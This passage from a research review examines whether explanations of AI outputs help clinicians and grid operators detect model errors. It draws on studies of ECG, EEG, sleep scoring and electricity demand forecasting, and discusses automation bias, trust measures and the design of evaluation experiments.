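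Such an experiment needs more experts than most studies recruit. Suppose experts catch 50 per cent of errors without explanations, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 65 per cent. The researchers would need about 166 judgements of wrong outputs in each group if the judgements were independent. If each expert judged ten wrong outputs, and judgements by the same expert had a correlation of 0.05, the number would rise to about 241, or 25 experts per group. The 12 participants in the skin study made 36 such judgements in total.

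If a model is normally wrong 20 per cent of the time, each expert would have to judge 50 recordings to encounter ten errors, which would take an hour and 40 minutes at two minutes per recording. Researchers could save time by making half the outputs wrong, as *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* did, but experts who notice the frequent errors will become more suspicious than they would be at work.

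## Trust, reliance and error detection in clinical monitoring

In six studies from 2023 to 2026, clinicians looked at explanations of heart traces, brain signals, sleep recordings or patient histories. Each study had between 2 and 23 participants, so an experiment with 25 experts in each group would be larger than any of them. None reported what share of a model's errors people caught with and without explanations. In one study, clinicians saw something close to a concept. In the others, they saw attributions, sometimes with confidence scores or written text.

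### A coloured QT interval

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians who regularly read ECGs. The researchers showed them traces on which a rule-based algorithm had coloured the QT interval, using cool colours if it was normal and warm colours if it was prolonged. This is close to a concept explanation, because the colour stands for a named clinical property that a clinician can check by measuring the interval. However, the rule is the whole algorithm, so there is no separate model for the colours to misrepresent.

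Most of the clinicians distrusted the automated readings that ECG machines already print. One junior doctor recalled a machine that labelled a trace as a STEMI, a serious type of heart attack, when the doctor could not see one. The doctor was terrified, and the machine gave no explanation beyond the label.

Most of the clinicians did not particularly want to know how a future algorithm reached its answer, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One emergency doctor wanted to know less, because there is no time to think about a computer's reasoning while treating a patient. This preference is reasonable if accuracy is guaranteed, but clinicians need to verify predictions because no one can guarantee that the next one is right.

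Two comments suggest how a concept display could lead to over-reliance. One clinician said a coloured section showed that the system had detected that part of the trace, which "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". Another worried that drawing attention to one area would lead people to neglect others.

The clinicians surveyed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues disagreed about whether an algorithm should highlight abnormalities or name a condition. Some preferred abnormalities because these leave the diagnosis to the doctor, who knows more about the patient. Such a display would show concepts without a prediction, leaving the doctor less to accept uncritically. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues asked only about attitudes, so they could not tell whether either display improves decisions. Furby and colleagues observed doctors using concepts in a study of skin disease, but had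 no comparison group.

### Frequency bands and an excused false alarm

Some attributions score properties that experts can name, which makes them more like concepts than a heatmap over time points is. Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023), in *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction*, built three kinds of model to warn epilepsy patients of seizures. They then showed 10 data scientists and 10 clinicians explanations that included counterfactuals, plots of the model's output over time, and scores for features such as the power in a frequency band.

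The models were poor. The best of the three kinds predicted an average of 17 per cent of a patient's seizures and did better than chance in only 7 of 40 patients. The experts interviewed therefore had plenty of opportunity to find fault with the models.

For one patient, five of the seven features in a logistic regression model concerned gamma activity (above 30 Hz). The clinicians found this suspicious because scalp electrodes do not fully capture gamma rhythms, and they thought the model might be reacting to artefacts such as those from movement. The feature names gave them a reason to question what the model had learned, which a heatmap that only marked moments in the recording would not have done. However, their suspicion was about the model as a whole and not a particular alarm.

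The same patient's model raised a false alarm some time before a seizure. A plot showed its output rising steadily after midnight, crossing the alarm threshold and reaching its maximum shortly before the seizure. All the interviewees accepted the false alarm, reasoning that the brain's transition towards a seizure may have begun earlier than assumed in the training data.

The early alarm may have been correct, because the researchers had to choose a length for the pre-seizure period, between 30 and 60 minutes, and nobody knows its true length. But the same reasoning could excuse almost any early alarm that a seizure eventually follows, and the gamma features suggest that something other than an approaching seizure caused this one. Clinicians cannot see a seizure coming in an EEG several minutes ahead, so they could not tell from the signal which explanation was right. Pinto and colleagues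 treat such explanations as hypotheses that researchers must test on more data, and conclude that explanations are more useful for improving a system than for justifying its decisions.

### Eight sleep scorers

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) measured the performance as well as the opinions of eight professional sleep scorers, all with at least four years' experience. The scorers marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in the EEG. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Each scorer spent about five and a half hours on the study.

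The scorers worked in three conditions:

- **Manual scoring.** They marked arousals without help.
- **Black-box help.** A neural network suggested where arousals began.
- **Transparent help.** The scorers saw the same kind of suggestions with attributions for the ten most influential channels. They also saw the model's confidence at every moment, its decision threshold, the most likely onset of each arousal, and a chart of which channels mattered most overall.

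Scorers used each kind of help in two types of session. In the "start" sessions, they saw the suggestions from the beginning. In the quality-check sessions, they first marked the recording alone and then revised their work with the suggestions in view. Every scorer completed all four combinations in random order, each using a recording of about three hours of sleep from a different patient.

Kraft and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of marked arousals that are correct) with recall (the share of true arousals that are marked).

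| Timing and kind of help | Scorers with AI, F1 | AI alone, F1 | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, black box | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 min |
| Start, transparent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 min |
| Quality check, black box | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| Quality check, transparent | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 min |

The paper's headline result is that transparent help in the quality check improved performance by about 30 per cent over black-box help. This figure compares the ratio of the scorers' F1 to the AI's, which was 0.90 with transparent help and 0.69 with black-box help. The scorers' own F1 was only 13 per cent higher with transparent help, at 0.59 against 0.52. The rest of the improvement arises because the AI did worse on the recording that came with transparent help, which raised the ratio. When help was available from the start, the scorers' F1 was lower with transparent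 help, although the ratio was higher.

Kraft and colleagues divided the scorers' results by the AI's score to correct for some recordings being harder than others. This correction is fair only if recordings that are hard for the AI are equally hard for people. All eight scorers saw the same patient in a given condition, so adding more scorers would not have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of the patient.

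Copying suggestions also raises the ratio. A scorer who accepted every suggestion without reading it and marked nothing else would get a ratio of 1.00, higher than the average in any of the four conditions. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that a high ratio may reflect trust or compliance rather than improvement.

The quality-check sessions allow a better comparison, because each scorer had already marked the same recording alone. The paper reports how close the total number of arousals came to the reference, on a scale where 1 is a perfect count. The average rose from 0.72 to 0.82 with transparent help and from 0.73 to 0.78 with black-box help. The gain was larger with transparent help, but neither gain was statistically significant.

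### Two standards for a correct arousal

Whether AI help improved the scoring depends on whose arousal labels are treated as correct. The table above uses the labels the AI was trained on, which came from routine work at one German hospital, with one expert per patient. Kraft and colleagues also built a consensus from the participants' unaided marks and the hospital's labels, giving more weight to scorers who tended to agree with the others. They applied both standards to the two quality-check recordings.

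| | F1, hospital's labels | F1, consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers with AI | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |

AI help clearly improved scoring when measured against the hospital's labels (p = 0.012), but made no difference when measured against the consensus. The first comparison favours AI help, because the AI had learned to imitate the hospital's labels, and the second favours unaided scoring, because the consensus consisted largely of marks that scorers had made without help. Cautiously interpreted, the results suggest that the AI moved scorers towards the hospital's style. This has some value, because scorers varied less with help and a clinic may want consistent results, but it does not show that they found more real arousals for the right reasons.

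The experts agreed only slightly better than chance on where arousals occurred (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In this task, a competent colleague might therefore accept an AI suggestion that is scored as an error against the consensus.

### What happened to the wrong suggestions

Kraft and colleagues conclude that scorers could not reliably tell right AI suggestions from wrong ones, as judged by the consensus. Their published counts allow a rough check. The two quality-check recordings contained 76 consensus arousals, and the AI made 210 suggestions, 73 right and 137 wrong.

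Working alone, the eight scorers missed a total of 201 consensus arousals, and the AI had flagged at least 177 of these. With its help they found 101 of the missed arousals, which is between 50 and 57 per cent of the correct suggestions that were new to them. They also added 273 false arousals. They therefore accepted between 25 and 37 per cent of the wrong suggestions that were new to them, depending on how many of the AI's mistakes they had already made alone.

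The estimate assumes that nearly everything the scorers added was an AI suggestion, and it ignores the few marks they deleted. If it is roughly right, the scorers had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad, but not enough to improve F1, because most of the new suggestions were wrong. They added 2.7 false arousals for every real one they recovered, so their recall rose, their precision fell, and F1 did not change.

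These counts combine black-box and transparent help, so they don't show whether explanations improved error detection. Scorers generally added more events with transparent help than with black-box help. Half of them also deleted at least one of their own marks with transparent help, but only one did so with black-box help. Explanations seem to have made people more willing to change their work, but the paper does not report whether the changes were more often right.

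Raising the AI's decision threshold would have been simpler and might have done more. The developers had set it low, at 0.11, so that the AI would miss few arousals. A threshold of 0.29 would have increased the AI's own F1 against the consensus from 0.51 to 0.59, slightly above what scorers achieved with its help. Kraft and colleagues picked 0.29 using the test data, so the gain is somewhat optimistic, but four of the eight scorers also asked for a higher threshold. One complained of having to look at too many false arousals.

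### High trust and one scorer's shortcut

On a scale from 1 to 10, the scorers' average trust was 8.8 for the transparent AI and 7.3 for the black box. Their average confidence in their own manual scoring was 8.4. All eight said that the explanations were completely understandable and helped them validate suggestions.

In the explanations, breathing movements and pulse topped the chart of the most influential channels, although the guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG. This might have worried the participants, and a few comments mentioned it. One participant observed that the AI used very different data from those a human scorer normally looks at, and another suggested that it should give priority to the EEG. The average plausibility rating was still 8.5.

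The chart may also have misrepresented the model. Kraft and colleagues calculated the attributions by comparison with random noise, which they acknowledge could distort the scores for some channels. They saw this as a chance to test whether participants would recognise unfaithful explanations, but they report ratings and comments, not how many faults participants noticed.

They found the clearest sign of misplaced trust in one scorer, who said the AI had marked 95 per cent of arousals correctly. The AI had flagged 96 per cent of the arousals in the consensus, so the scorer was nearly right about how many it found. But 65 per cent of its suggestions were false by the same standard, and the scorer accepted many of the false ones. In the quality check, the scorer's missed arousals fell from 20 to 1, while false arousals rose from 156 to 236. A model that rarely misses anything can seem more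 accurate than it is, because people remember that it found what they were looking for.

Even if transparent help did improve performance, the attributions may not have been the reason. Scorers rated the running confidence score about as highly as the attributions for individual arousals (8.5 and 8.4), and one wanted the confidence score and threshold when they were absent. A confidence score can direct attention to doubtful suggestions without explaining them. Transparent sessions also took about twice as long, partly because the protocol required people to engage with the explanations. The extra time alone might have led to more careful work. To separate these causes, researchers would need one group with only confidence scores and another with a different task that took equally long.

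### Help from the start or as a later check

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated suggestion replace one's own search for evidence. It can lead people to accept false alarms and to overlook events that the system did not flag. The scorer who trusted the AI most is an example of the second problem. In the session with black-box help from the start, this person looked only at the suggestions and finished in five minutes, compared with a median of 18.

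This shortcut gave the scorer the most accurate count in that condition, because the AI happened to do well on that recording. In a study that measured only results, the scorer who relied most on the AI would have ranked first. On a recording where the AI missed many arousals, the same shortcut would have left them all unmarked.

Asking people to finish their own reading first prevents this shortcut. In the sleep study, counts were more accurate when scorers got help only after their own reading. They undercounted arousals by a median of 14 per cent in the transparent quality check and by 43 per cent with black-box help from the start. Part of this advantage is almost automatic, because scorers working alone found too few arousals and in the quality check they mostly added marks. Adding marks brings a low count closer to the reference even if the marks are in the wrong places. For individual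 arousals, where misplaced marks don't make up for missed ones, timing had no significant overall effect.

The later check also took about twice as long, and six of the eight scorers preferred to have help from the start. One of them warned that starting with help was tempting for newcomers. Kraft and colleagues suggest help from the start for routine work, and a later check for audits, training and difficult cases. That seems sensible if the clinic has first measured how often the AI misses events, because people are most likely to stop looking for themselves during routine work.

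Studies outside time series give further reasons for caution. According to a literature summary by Kraft and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people often followed wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to think first. In a chest X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues (2024), radiologists who saw explanations tied to features of the image were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's advice, than those who saw explanations based on prototypes. The radiologists were unaware of much of this influence. If the same is true of people who read heart traces or EEGs, asking them how an explanation affected their judgement will miss much of its effect.

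### More confidence without a clear gain in accuracy

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system for patients whom doctors follow over many visits. Its explanations combine a curve of the patient's predicted risk over time, attributions for measurements such as albumin, comparisons with other patients, and a language model's summary. Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and medical students, each assessed five patients with the system and five without AI.

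Participants' average confidence rose from 3.29 without the system to 3.71 with it on a five-point scale (p = 0.018). Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight of the participants, who estimated whether patients with kidney failure would die within a year. Their accuracy was 62.5 per cent without the system and 72.5 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). The average confidence of these eight rose from 3.63 to 3.90.

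The accuracy figures look less impressive compared with two simple baselines. The model alone was right about eight of the ten patients. Its published precision and recall imply that three of the ten died, so answering "low risk" every time would have been right for seven.

They also imply that the model made just two errors: it missed one death and predicted one that did not happen. Each participant used the system for half of the patients, so they saw about one error on average, which is too few for the study to show whether the explanations helped people catch mistakes. The study compared the system with no AI at all, so any change in confidence could have come from the prediction itself, the charts or the written summary.

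Some of the clinicians interviewed did find errors in explanations. A chief physician noticed that the language model had flagged a digestive disease when the recorded value was zero, and said that doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. Another chief physician objected when the system gave a high rank to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a context where this went against conventional knowledge. Experts evidently check explanations against the record, at least when something looks odd, but they have no such prompt to check when an explanation fits both the record and their expectations.

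Zhu and colleagues also argue that senior clinicians tested the AI's logic while junior ones used it to structure their thinking. In the screen recordings, the senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often. With the system, the senior group's accuracy rose from 56 to 80 per cent and the junior group's fell from 73.3 to 60. This difference would be important if confirmed, but the accuracy figures come from five senior and three junior clinicians, and neither change was significant.

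### Approval of correct examples

In some studies, clinicians judge explanations without making any decisions. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents a heartbeat classifier whose inputs are mostly measurements, including some that cardiologists use, such as QRS width. An attribution method scores the measurements, and a language model turns the scores into a short report. In one example, the report attributes an abnormal beat to a QRS width of 162 milliseconds and an inverted T-wave. A cardiologist could check both on the trace, so this kind of text is easier to verify than most.

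Twelve cardiologists rated such reports. Eleven agreed that a report increased their trust in the prediction, ten found the explanation of an abnormal beat clear, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Khalid and colleagues describe this as strong validation, but also call the survey formative feedback and not a clinical validation. Both reports they print explain correct predictions, and they give no ratings for reports that explain wrong ones.

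A survey that includes only correct predictions cannot show whether people would catch wrong ones. Suppose two cardiologists each rate ten correct reports. One measures every interval and considers other diagnoses, while the other approves anything that reads well. Both approve all ten, and their ratings would differ only if some of the predictions were wrong.

A harder test could include the classifier's most frequent confusion, which is between premature beats from the heart's upper and lower chambers. It mixes up 6.4 per cent of these beats. Some beats from the upper chambers spread through the heart abnormally, which widens the QRS complex and makes them look like beats from the lower chambers. If the system misclassified such a beat, the report could correctly state that the complex was wide but wrongly conclude that the beat came from the lower chambers. A cardiologist who checked the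 measurement would find it accurate, and would have to look at the surrounding rhythm to catch the error. A report about a single beat does not describe that rhythm.

Disapproval of explanations is equally hard to interpret. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) showed two physicians GradCAM heatmaps for a model that predicted a patient's sex from an ECG with 74 per cent accuracy. Both physicians expected the heatmaps to highlight the same part of each heartbeat, but they usually did not, and neither physician could find a feature that was consistently highlighted. Their confidence in the model decreased.

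Storås and colleagues made heatmaps only for ECGs that the model had classified correctly, and they picked the 15 for closer review from those classified with the highest certainty. The physicians therefore became more sceptical of predictions that were right, although lower confidence in a model that is wrong in a quarter of cases may be a good thing. They couldn't have checked the predictions anyway, because the model predicted the patient's sex, which doctors don't know how to tell from an ECG. They asked instead for the predicted probabilities and the make-up of the training data.

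ECG heatmaps were also rated only slightly useful in a usability study, averaging about 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) cite the study in *From signal to bedside*, a letter responding to Arends and colleagues' tests of attribution methods. They point out that an explanation can be slightly helpful and still misleading. A heatmap that highlights the part of a trace that looks right may strengthen a clinician's first impression without being faithful to the model.

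As of June 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues considered the effect of ECG attributions on clinical decisions "largely unexplored". They called for randomised studies that measure how often clinicians override errors with and without explanations, and whether clinicians' confidence matches their accuracy.

### The case against measuring reliance

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that even such experiments may measure the wrong thing. Researchers usually judge clinical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance, and performance on the AI's own task. With all of these measures, they treat the clinician as someone who accepts or rejects an output, which Sivaraman and colleagues think misses much of what clinicians do with AI.

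Their first objection is that people often rely on AI only in part. A clinician may follow one element of a recommendation and ignore the rest, or be influenced by it without adopting it. The sleep study supports this. Scorers could adjust a suggested region before accepting it, and the scorer who finished in five minutes relied on the AI mainly to decide which stretches to skip. Counting accepted and rejected suggestions would have missed this reliance, because the scorer never looked at those stretches.

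Sivaraman and colleagues also object that experiments can give the AI an unrealistic role. Participants typically review a case and then consult the AI, but in a hospital its output may arrive as an alert after the doctor has ordered treatment. People who take the advice seriously in an experiment may find it unnecessary at work. This especially affects explanations, because a paid participant might spend a minute studying a list of concepts, but a nurse with several alarms sounding will not.

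Their strongest argument is that the harm from accepting wrong advice depends on what the clinician does next. Suppose a monitor wrongly reports a dangerous arrhythmia, and two clinicians accept the report. One repeats the ECG, finds nothing and lets the patient go home. The other immediately gives a drug with serious side effects. A count of accepted errors treats both as equally over-reliant, although only the second put the patient at risk. Wrong advice can even improve care if it prompts a test that reveals another problem.

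Clinicians may also value explanations for purposes other than making decisions, and Sivaraman et al. mention communicating with patients and justifying decisions to colleagues. In the study by Zhu et al., a nurse described the system as a small alarm bell that could help in talking to patients at follow-up visits. Measuring only diagnostic accuracy would not capture these benefits. However, they depend on the prediction being right, because a clear explanation can also help a clinician persuade a patient of something false.

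Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in the context of the clinician's wider work. Error detection remains essential when the response to an output is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether a patient takes rescue medication after a seizure warning. For other tasks, researchers could record what clinicians do next as well as whether they agree with the AI. In the arrhythmia example, they would count a repeated ECG as a successful check, even if the clinician had at first believed the alarm.

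## Checking and adjusting forecasts in energy systems

A grid operator who doubts a forecast of electricity demand can adjust it and soon see from the measured demand whether the change helped. Control rooms are therefore a good place to test whether explanations help people catch errors, but researchers have rarely run such tests there.

### Adjust the forecast or leave it

Companies that run high-voltage grids must keep generation equal to demand at all times. They use hourly forecasts of the next day's demand to decide which power stations should run. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow and colleagues, 2025) describes how control-room operators assess the risks of the situation, then adjust the forecast or leave it alone. An adjustment may correct a known bias in the model or allow for something outside its data, such as storm damage.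 Operators sometimes have to decide quickly, when a mistake could have serious consequences.

Triebe and colleagues argue that operators need a simple model they can understand intuitively, a clear account of how much each input changed the forecast, and a range that shows how uncertain the forecast is. They reject many deep learning models because these offer little insight into how inputs become outputs. They prefer an additive model, which calculates separate components and adds them.

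They built one with data from MISO, which oversees a wholesale electricity market across 15 US states. Its components are a long-term trend, recurring daily, weekly and yearly patterns, the effect of the last 15 days' demand, the effect of the forecast temperature, and offsets for US holidays. These components are close to concepts and add up to the forecast by design, and an operator can see how many megawatts (MW) each one contributes. But the temperature and recent-demand components are neural networks, so the operator can't see why they contribute the amounts they do.

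The model's average error across 37 utilities was 4.21 per cent, compared with 5.53 per cent for XGBoost. On a measure that scales each utility's error by how hard its demand is to predict, the two were almost equal (0.58 and 0.59). The comparison included no deep network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy operators lose by choosing an additive model instead of one. The loss could be large, since when Hertel and colleagues forecast a week of demand for a German grid, the typical error was 263 MW for a transformer and 387 MW for XGBoost.

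Additive models also can't represent interactions. Triebe and colleagues acknowledge that their model would be wrong if hot weather affected demand differently on weekdays and weekends.

Two examples illustrate the benefits. After a hurricane, an operator could subtract the forecast demand of disconnected substations. At the start of the COVID-19 lockdowns, an operator could have changed the weekly pattern and left the temperature effect unchanged. However, the recent-demand component would already carry over part of the lockdown's drop in demand, so an operator who also changed the weekly pattern could count that part twice.

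### How a forecast differs from a diagnosis

The experts in the sleep study could not agree on where arousals occurred, so the researchers had no firm standard for a correct decision. Demand forecasts have one, because meters record what happened. If f is the model's forecast, a the operator's adjusted forecast and y the measured demand, then the adjustment's gain is:

gain = |y − f| − |y − a|

Suppose the model forecasts 900 MW, the operator lowers this to 860 MW, and demand turns out to be 870 MW. The adjustment reduces the error from 30 MW to 10 MW, a gain of 20 MW. A negative gain would mean the adjustment made the forecast worse.

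*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) notes that European demand figures are provisional at first, so an operator who learns from the early figures may later be judged against revised ones.

Measured demand also can't confirm the explanation, because a meter records total demand and not how much of it was due to heat. If a model adds 50 MW too much for heat and subtracts 50 MW too much for a holiday, the forecast will be perfect even though both parts of the explanation are wrong. Triebe and colleagues found similar cancelling between substations. Around noon one Friday, the utility-wide error fell while the errors for individual substations grew.

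Quick feedback can also make people too sceptical of a model's forecasts. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) cites experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose a human forecaster instead, even after seeing the algorithm outperform the human. Operators may similarly remember a bad forecast and make many unnecessary adjustments afterwards.

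### A hot evening on a local holiday

Suppose a model forecasts demand of 940 MW in one district between 7 and 8 pm tomorrow. It starts from 670 MW for a mild day off, then adds 150 MW for a hot evening and 120 MW for an ordinary working day. But tomorrow is a local holiday, which is missing from the model's calendar.

| Display | What the operator can see | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
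| Forecast alone | The total, and how it compares with similar days | The total |
| Attributions | How much each input raised or lowered the forecast | The total, or an input such as the holiday setting |
| Concepts | That the model assumed a hot evening and an ordinary working day | The total, or the wrong concept if the model accepts corrections |

An operator who sees only the forecast of 940 MW can't tell whether the model has already allowed for the holiday. The operator might look up last year's holiday and find that demand was 120 MW below normal, but subtracting 120 MW would count the holiday twice if the forecast already includes it. The operator could also compare the forecast with last week's demand, but the hot weather would obscure the holiday's effect.

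With concepts, the operator can easily see the mistake and change "ordinary working day" to no, which lowers the forecast to 820 MW. This works only if the model responds to the correction as the label suggests. ConceptTS forecast air pollution less accurately when given the correct labels, and correcting the hour of day helped reliably in only one of the two versions of van Sprang and colleagues' electricity forecaster.

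Attributions could point to the same mistake, but the scores may hide its importance. Suppose the model's holiday setting is "no", and the display uses Shapley values with a background in which 3 per cent of the days are holidays. If a holiday lowers forecast demand by 120 MW, the average effect of the setting is −3.6 MW, so "no holiday" gets a score of only +3.6 MW. An operator could easily dismiss the setting, although changing it would lower the forecast by 120 MW. Concepts scored against the same background would have the same problem, so a display meant for corrections should show what would happen if the operator changed the value.

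Hertel and colleagues found a holiday effect in their forecaster that was even harder to interpret. In two forecasts for December, the holiday input raised predicted demand on weekdays. They suggest that the model had learned to predict low demand throughout December, with weeks without holidays as exceptions. An operator would need to know this to understand a positive holiday score on an ordinary weekday.

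Concepts don't help an operator find an error caused by something they leave out. Suppose the concepts "hot day" and "ordinary working day" are both correct for tomorrow, but a steelworks that uses 80 MW has closed for repairs. The forecast will still be 80 MW too high, and an operator who has confirmed both concepts may be less likely to look for another reason to adjust it.

### When a more accurate forecast costs more

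Suppose demand on the holiday turns out to be 850 MW because more people than usual are at home with the air conditioning on. The model's forecast of 940 MW was 90 MW too high, and the operator's corrected forecast of 820 MW was 30 MW too low. The correction reduced the error by 60 MW, which is its gain.

But a shortage usually costs more than a surplus. If each surplus megawatt-hour costs $20 and each missing one costs $80, the original forecast would have cost $1,800 and the corrected one costs $2,400. The operator found a real error and made the forecast more accurate, but the correction cost the company an extra $600.

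With these costs, the company should plan for a level that demand has an 80 per cent chance of staying below, since 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8. The operator therefore needs both the right concepts and the range that Triebe and colleagues ask for. Correcting the concept "ordinary working day" should move the whole range, and the operator can then choose a level within it.

Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, warn that a model can appear safe by always forecasting too much. They call this "fake safety" and propose measuring how far forecasts are inflated as well as how often they fall short. The same check would be useful for people who adjust forecasts, because an operator who adds 100 MW every evening will rarely end up with a forecast that is too low, but may not have recognised any faulty forecasts.

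### What people have said about forecast explanations

Most of the evidence from people concerns what they like or think they understand. In *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*, Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2025) surveyed the experts they had interviewed and five more energy specialists about a system that forecasts home energy use. Operational managers were willing to give up some accuracy for clearer explanations. They liked charts of the most important inputs and "what-if" explanations, which show how an action would change the forecast.

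The survey's stated aim was to persuade decision-makers to adopt the model, assuming it was accurate enough, by increasing their trust in its predictions. That is almost the opposite of helping them find its errors. Forecasts for homes also inform different decisions from forecasts used in a control room. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) similarly distinguishes operators, who want to know why tomorrow's forecast is low before committing reserves, from plant owners, who want to know which conditions reduce output.

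Two older experiments used sales forecasts. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people ten monthly forecasts of how many deals a consultancy would close. Twenty people saw attributions from LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, 20 saw Shapley-based attributions (SHAP), and 20 saw no explanation. Participants called the LIME explanation helpful in 86 of 200 cases and the SHAP explanation in 82. Those who saw no explanation said they understood the forecast in only 7 of 200 cases.

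Only participants who were given explanations could say whether one had helped, so the groups answered different questions. Nobody had to judge whether a forecast was right. The two methods also gave different explanations for December 2018. In LIME's explanation, the top-ranked input was the time sales staff spent in meetings, which lowered the forecast. SHAP's ranked November's meetings about top clients first, and all five of its leading inputs raised the forecast. Participants found the two methods about equally helpful overall, so their ratings can't be used to decide which to believe.

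Lučić's thesis includes a study of large forecasting errors, first published as *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2019). The study used a model that predicted sales at a Dutch retailer's stores, and about 4 per cent of its predictions had large errors. LIME was of little use in explaining them. For example, LIME ranked advertising costs among the top five inputs for 18.8 per cent of large errors and 18.7 per cent of other predictions.

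Lučić instead gave people a table of the five most important inputs, showing each one's value and the range in which the model would have made a reasonable prediction. For example, one store's advertising costs were 18,161, above the range of 8,290 to 15,322. The 75 participants were retail staff and university researchers. The 44 who saw such tables were asked comprehension questions, such as whether a prediction would have a large error, and answered 81.1 per cent correctly. The other 31 saw no explanation and were not asked these questions.

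People who saw the tables agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors. Their trust in the model, confidence in its outputs and support for using it did not differ significantly from the other group's. This is a reasonable response to learning about a model's mistakes, and it is evidence against using trust to measure understanding. However, the groups were small, and Lučić recruited them one after the other instead of assigning people at random.

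An operator could not use the tables to check tonight's forecast, because calculating the ranges requires the actual outcome. The tables also don't separate large errors from other predictions well. All five inputs were outside their ranges in 48 per cent of large errors, but also in 24 per cent of other predictions. Because large errors are rare, only about 8 per cent of the predictions with all five inputs out of range would have been large errors.

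In a 1999 experiment closer to the operator's task, Goodwin and Fildes found that explaining the rationale of a statistical forecast improved people's adjustments when the series had a simple pattern, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). The review adds that adjustments can improve accuracy when they bring in important information the model lacks. A local holiday would be an example. But most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) reports from earlier research that people who change forecasts manually can add bias or overreact to events, and may not document their changes.

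As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested concept explanations with energy operators. Triebe and colleagues argue from examples and did not test their displays with operators. Hertel and colleagues judged their real-world explanations by whether they agreed with domain knowledge. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes an experiment in which people use a forecast to decide whether to shut off a power grid, with or without a note about how much confidence the forecast deserves. The experiment was designed for 300 members of the public and compares ways of presenting confidence, not concepts.

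### What the logs could reveal

Operators already make the decisions that such a study would need when they manually adjust demand forecasts. Market monitors at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, publish the average size of these adjustments. According to CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), adjustments for the hour before 7 p.m. averaged about 1,400 MW in the market that schedules power every 15 minutes, but only 430 MW in the 5-minute market.

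Such a large gap suggests that many of these adjustments have a purpose other than predicting demand more accurately. CAISO explains that operators also use them to keep spare generating capacity ready, and that the gap contributes to higher prices in the 15-minute market. The gain formula would count a deliberate safety margin as a mistake whenever the extra capacity turned out to be unnecessary. A useful log would therefore record the operator's reason, distinguishing "I expect less demand" from "I want more reserve".

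Reasons would also help explain how adjustments change over time. The largest average morning adjustment rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to 770 MW in 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, evening adjustments peaked at just over 1,000 MW, about 400 MW lower than a year earlier, according to CAISO's *2025 fourth quarter report on market issues and performance* (2026). *Department of Market Monitoring update* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports significantly fewer adjustments from May to July 2026 in a separate process that secures extra capacity after the day-ahead market. Fewer adjustments don't necessarily mean better forecasts, because CAISO has made reducing them a priority.

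Unless logs keep the model's original forecast, nobody can tell what the person contributed. *On particle filters applied to electricity load forecasting* (2012) describes how the French company EDF averaged two forecasts that both included manual adjustments. Public comparisons have the same limitation. *EnergyBench* (2026) compares finished forecasts, so it doesn't show whether grid operators' staff improved what their own models produced. It found that European operators' published forecasts were still better overall than those of the AI models it tested. For demand, the closest models had 4 and 6 per cent more error, which could be due to chance. These models did slightly better than the operators in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, and much worse in France.

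*Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting* (2025) proposes recording when and how users change a forecast, the context and the resulting error. *JudgeCast* (2026) offers categories for sorting the failures, based on a system that adjusts forecasts automatically:

- **Wrong direction.** The adjustment moves the forecast away from what happens.
- **Unnecessary adjustment.** The original forecast was already close.
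- **Missed reversal.** The forecast needs a correction in one direction for some hours and in the other direction later, but the adjustment goes mostly one way. A holiday might lower demand in the morning and raise it in the evening.

Fok and Weld object to grading single decisions by their outcome. Their objection applies to unnecessary adjustments, because sometimes nothing known at the time indicates that the original forecast will be accurate.

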